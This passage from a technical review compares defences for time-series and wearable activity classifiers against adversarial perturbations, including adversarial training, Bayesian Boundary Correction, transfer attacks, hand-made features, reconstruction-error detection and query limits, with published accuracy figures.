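*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) tested adversarial training on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. The attacks had full access to the model and a budget of 0.1. The table shows the accuracy of InceptionTime, a convolutional network, and its training time relative to the undefended version.

| Defence | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD | Training time |
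|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 48.6% | 43.7% | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 57.9% | 53.8% | 22 |
| One network, random alterations | 62.1% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 1.3 |
| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 62.9% | 55.9% | 6.5 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and recovered about 10 points under PGD. Defences that need less computation alter the input at random, for example by adding noise, smoothing the series or setting some readings to zero. The best of these averages the outputs of six networks, five trained with different alterations and one with none. It beat adversarial training under five of the six attacks and slightly raised clean accuracy, but a watch would have to run six networks instead of one.

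These defences may be less robust than they appear. Han explains that the random alterations disrupt attacks that follow gradients. But an attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations, and the experiments don't appear to include such an attack. A transferred perturbation doesn't use the defended model's gradients at all. None of the six attacks was a transfer attack, so we don't know how much these defences would help against the patient.

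### Correcting a classifier without retraining it

Companies may not want to retrain a model that already works. Bayesian Boundary Correction (BBC), from Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, leaves the trained classifier $f$ unchanged and adds several small two-layer networks $g_k$ after it. Here $f(x)$ stands for the classifier's logits. The defended model averages the resulting probabilities:

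$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x) + g_k(f(x))\big)_y.$$

TASAR later used this construction for its surrogates. The idea is that many decision boundaries classify clean data equally well but have different weak spots, so averaging over them should leave fewer places to attack. By default, $N$ is 5. With SGN as the classifier on NTU 60, accuracy under a white-box attack was 3.1% with one added network and 51.6% with five.

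The small networks learn from clean motions and from altered motions $x'$. BBC draws the altered motions at random from a distribution, so it doesn't depend on one particular attack:

$$p(x' \mid x, y) \propto \exp\big(Z(x')_y - \lambda\, d(x,x')\big).$$

$Z(x')_y$ is the defended model's logit for the true activity. The distance $d$ compares bone lengths, joint positions, velocities and accelerations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Most of the samples therefore stay close to motions a body could make.

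Wang and Diao ran the SMART attack on the defended models for up to 1,000 iterations with full access to the weights. On NTU 60, BBC raised MS-G3D's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 60.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.8%. ST-GCN, a weaker classifier, rose from 0% to 28.3% under attack. Across three datasets and four classifiers, BBC never lowered clean accuracy by more than one point. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, lowered it by 3 to 5 points on NTU 60 and left every classifier with 0% accuracy under SMART.

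BASAR is a query attack that always finds a misclassified motion, so BBC could only make that motion less natural. On HDM05, for example, BBC raised the average change in joint position for SGN from 0.84 to 1.05.

Wang and Diao left out transfer attacks because they considered SMART an unreliable test, as it often fails with certain surrogates. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022), which introduced BBC's forerunner BEAT, gives the same reason. This is a fair complaint about SMART, but *TASAR* later tested BEAT and TRADES with stronger transfer attacks. The table shows success rates on NTU 60, averaged over four pairs of surrogate and target with different architectures.

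| Transferred attack | Undefended target | TRADES | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASAR | 43.8% | 15.1% | 36.2% |
| Momentum | 19.9% | 12.6% | 22.8% |

TRADES, which looked useless against the white-box SMART attack, cut TASAR's success by about two thirds. BEAT cut it by less than a fifth, and the momentum attack fooled models defended with BEAT slightly more often than undefended ones. When the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, TASAR fooled the BEAT-defended models 98% to 100% of the time. This may be because the surrogate was the same trained network that BEAT leaves unchanged inside the defended model.

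A likely explanation is that the Bayesian defence, BBC, mainly weakens the gradients. Wang and Diao report that the average gradient approaches zero as they add networks, and they attribute some of the robustness to this. A perturbation computed on another model doesn't need that gradient. They deny that BBC masks gradients, and point out that a modified SMART, which averages gradients over several samples, lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. On CIFAR-10 images, BBC kept 93.9% accuracy under PGD, but they found it hard to defend against AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, which reduced accuracy to 15.5% even when BBC was added to a network pretrained for robustness.

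These results may overstate TRADES's robustness, since TASAR seems to have used ordinary surrogates, and an adversarially trained one might produce stronger attacks. But for a company worried about attackers who don't have its model's weights, the transferred results are a better guide than the white-box ranking, and they favour adversarial training.

### Private data, larger datasets and simpler models

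Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude their wearable study by recommending private training data, a large dataset from everyday life, and a non-parametric classifier such as a decision tree or nearest neighbours.

The case for keeping training data private rests on attacks transferring poorly between datasets. Baronov and colleagues similarly write that a surrogate should learn from the target's own training set. But when Sah and Ghasemzadeh split each dataset by wearer, so that the attacker had none of the target's training recordings, untargeted attacks still transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH. The attacker's recordings came from different people but involved the same kind of device, position and activities. Keeping data private therefore seems to help mainly when the data is hard to imitate. A patient who owns the right phone can record something similar, and an app that answers queries gives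 an attacker more information.

For companies without private data, Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest adding noise, removing fragile samples, or using principal component analysis, which compresses the data into fewer numbers. They didn't test these methods. In Han's experiments, Gaussian noise lowered InceptionTime's clean accuracy from 82.3% to 75.9%.

The advice on dataset size is based on Daily Log, the largest of the three datasets and the hardest to attack. However, UCI has twice as many windows as MHEALTH, and the untargeted iterative attack succeeded more often on UCI against all five target models. If dataset size were the main protection, the attack should have succeeded less often on UCI. Training the same model on increasingly large portions of one dataset would be a proper test of the effect of size.

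The advice on decision trees is the weakest. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tried five untargeted attacks on each of three datasets. Of the five target models, the decision tree was the easiest to fool in 10 of the 15 tests and was never the hardest.

The tree resisted the targeted iterative attack on UCI, but on Daily Log the attack scored higher against it than against the other four classifiers, although that score was low. On clean windows, the tree was 5 to 9 points less accurate than the neural network, while the nearest-neighbour classifier was only 1 to 3 points less accurate. However, the untargeted iterative attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier on more than half of the windows in every dataset.

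### Hand-made features

Hand-made features might also filter out a perturbation designed for a neural network. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifiers used histograms of oriented gradients, which divide an image into small cells and count the edges running in each direction. The attacker perturbed the pixels using VGG16, a deep network that learns its own features, with a budget of 4 or 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

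The table gives accuracy in the basic setup at the smaller budget. The last column is the accuracy on images held out of training.

| Classifier | Clean | Single-step | PGD | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Kernel support vector | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |

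Every classifier lost accuracy, and the single-step attack did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and feature setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details of the surrogate that are lost in the conversion to edge counts. Normalising contrast over larger blocks of cells helped most classifiers, and nearest neighbours fell only from 71.6% to 59.7%. The tree still lost about half its accuracy, falling from 41.2% to 20.2%.

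The first three accuracy columns come from the same photographs that trained the classifiers. The kernel classifier gets 74.3% of them right but only 33.4% of new ones, so it has largely memorised them. An altered photograph may no longer match the memorised one, and random noise might have a similar effect, but Hsain and colleagues didn't test it. The linear classifier is better evidence because it was almost as accurate on new images as on old ones. The attack cut its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, or about a third. This classifier also compressed its features with principal component analysis, so that fallback defence didn't stop the attack either.

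The design would suit wearables well because the attacker changes the raw input and the features are computed afterwards, whereas Sah and Ghasemzadeh edited the features directly. The numerical results are weak evidence about sensors, because the outcome would depend on which features the recogniser uses. For example, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 leaves the mean of an accelerometer window unchanged but can change its variance. The study does show that hand-made features do not guarantee safety.

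### Detection by reconstruction error

Instead of resisting a perturbation, the server could try to notice it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on genuine recordings, it rebuilds similar ones well and unusual ones badly. The server rejects a window when the reconstruction error is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\|x - r(x)\|_2 > \tau,$$

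where $r(x)$ is the rebuilt window. The classifier doesn't change, so the cost is the number of genuine windows that the server rejects.

Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method detected more than 95% of adversarial series in some tasks. In their own gesture experiments on UWave, it detected 98.9% to 100% of the examples transferred from a surrogate, depending on the target.

Attackers can adapt, though. For one UWave model, an LSTM, the detector caught 90.9% of AutoZOOM's examples but only 6.8% of those from BlackTreeS, which changes few readings. Across five models, the detection rate for BlackTreeS averaged 14.3%. Making the perturbation smaller was much less effective for the attacker. In one test, limiting its $L_2$ size reduced attack success from 48.7% to 18.5%.

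Detection also depends on which readings are changed. When Ding and colleagues changed the same number of readings at random positions, the detector caught 49.8% of the examples. A transfer attacker who cannot query the target would have to use a surrogate to find good positions, and could also train an autoencoder to check each example before using it. The near-perfect detection of transferred examples therefore applies to an attacker who ignores the detector.

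The published results don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters a lot for continuous monitoring. If the detector wrongly rejected 1% of genuine windows, it would discard about 56 of the 5,600 or so in an afternoon of sitting. Wang and Diao report a false-alarm rate for a different detector, which flags an image if added noise changes its label. It caught 63.2% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 11.0% of clean ones. *ReLATE+* (2025) combines detection with choosing a resilient model for time series.

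### Measures around the model

The company could also check whether several sensors agree. Feeding them all into one network isn't enough, since Kurniawan and colleagues could usually make a network trained on MHEALTH output the label they chose by changing the data from a single sensor. With separate classifiers for the wrist and the chest, an attacker would have to fool both. Encouragingly, perturbations made for one type of sensor rarely worked on another in those experiments. But a patient who controls the phone can alter its accelerometer and gyroscope data together, so the second sensor should be on a device the patient can't modify. None of the transfer experiments on worn sensors tested this defence.

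Smoothing labels over time takes less computation. If the app takes a majority vote over five windows and the attack succeeds on each one independently, an attack that fools 40% of single windows wins the vote 32% of the time, and one that fools 60% wins it 68% of the time. Smoothing would therefore weaken attacks that fool fewer than half of windows and strengthen those that fool more than half. In practice, success on neighbouring windows isn't independent, so the vote may make little difference. Smoothing can also erase a real fall that fills only one window. The percentages here are calculated, not measured, because the wearable studies didn't test smoothing against an attack.

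Limits on queries have clearer effects. Ding and colleagues note that commercial time-series services usually limit how often a customer can send requests. At 100 requests a day, the 23,227 queries that BASAR needed for one targeted skeleton motion would take 232 days. Collecting the 800 labels for training a surrogate would take eight days, or less with several accounts. These times are calculated from query counts, and the experiments here didn't run the attacks against a working limit.

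A service can also distort the scores it returns. Wang and Diao cite a defence of this kind that kept 78.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries per image, compared with 41.0% for an undefended network. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for the undefended network. The distortion misleads attackers who use the scores, but it does not protect against perturbations computed without them.

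Query limits have the same weakness, because a patient who trains a surrogate on public recordings can compute and test the whole perturbation at home. The patient then needs only one ordinary upload to submit the altered recording, and a limit strict enough to block it would also block every honest patient. A limit would still make success less certain by stopping the patient from uploading many versions until one worked.
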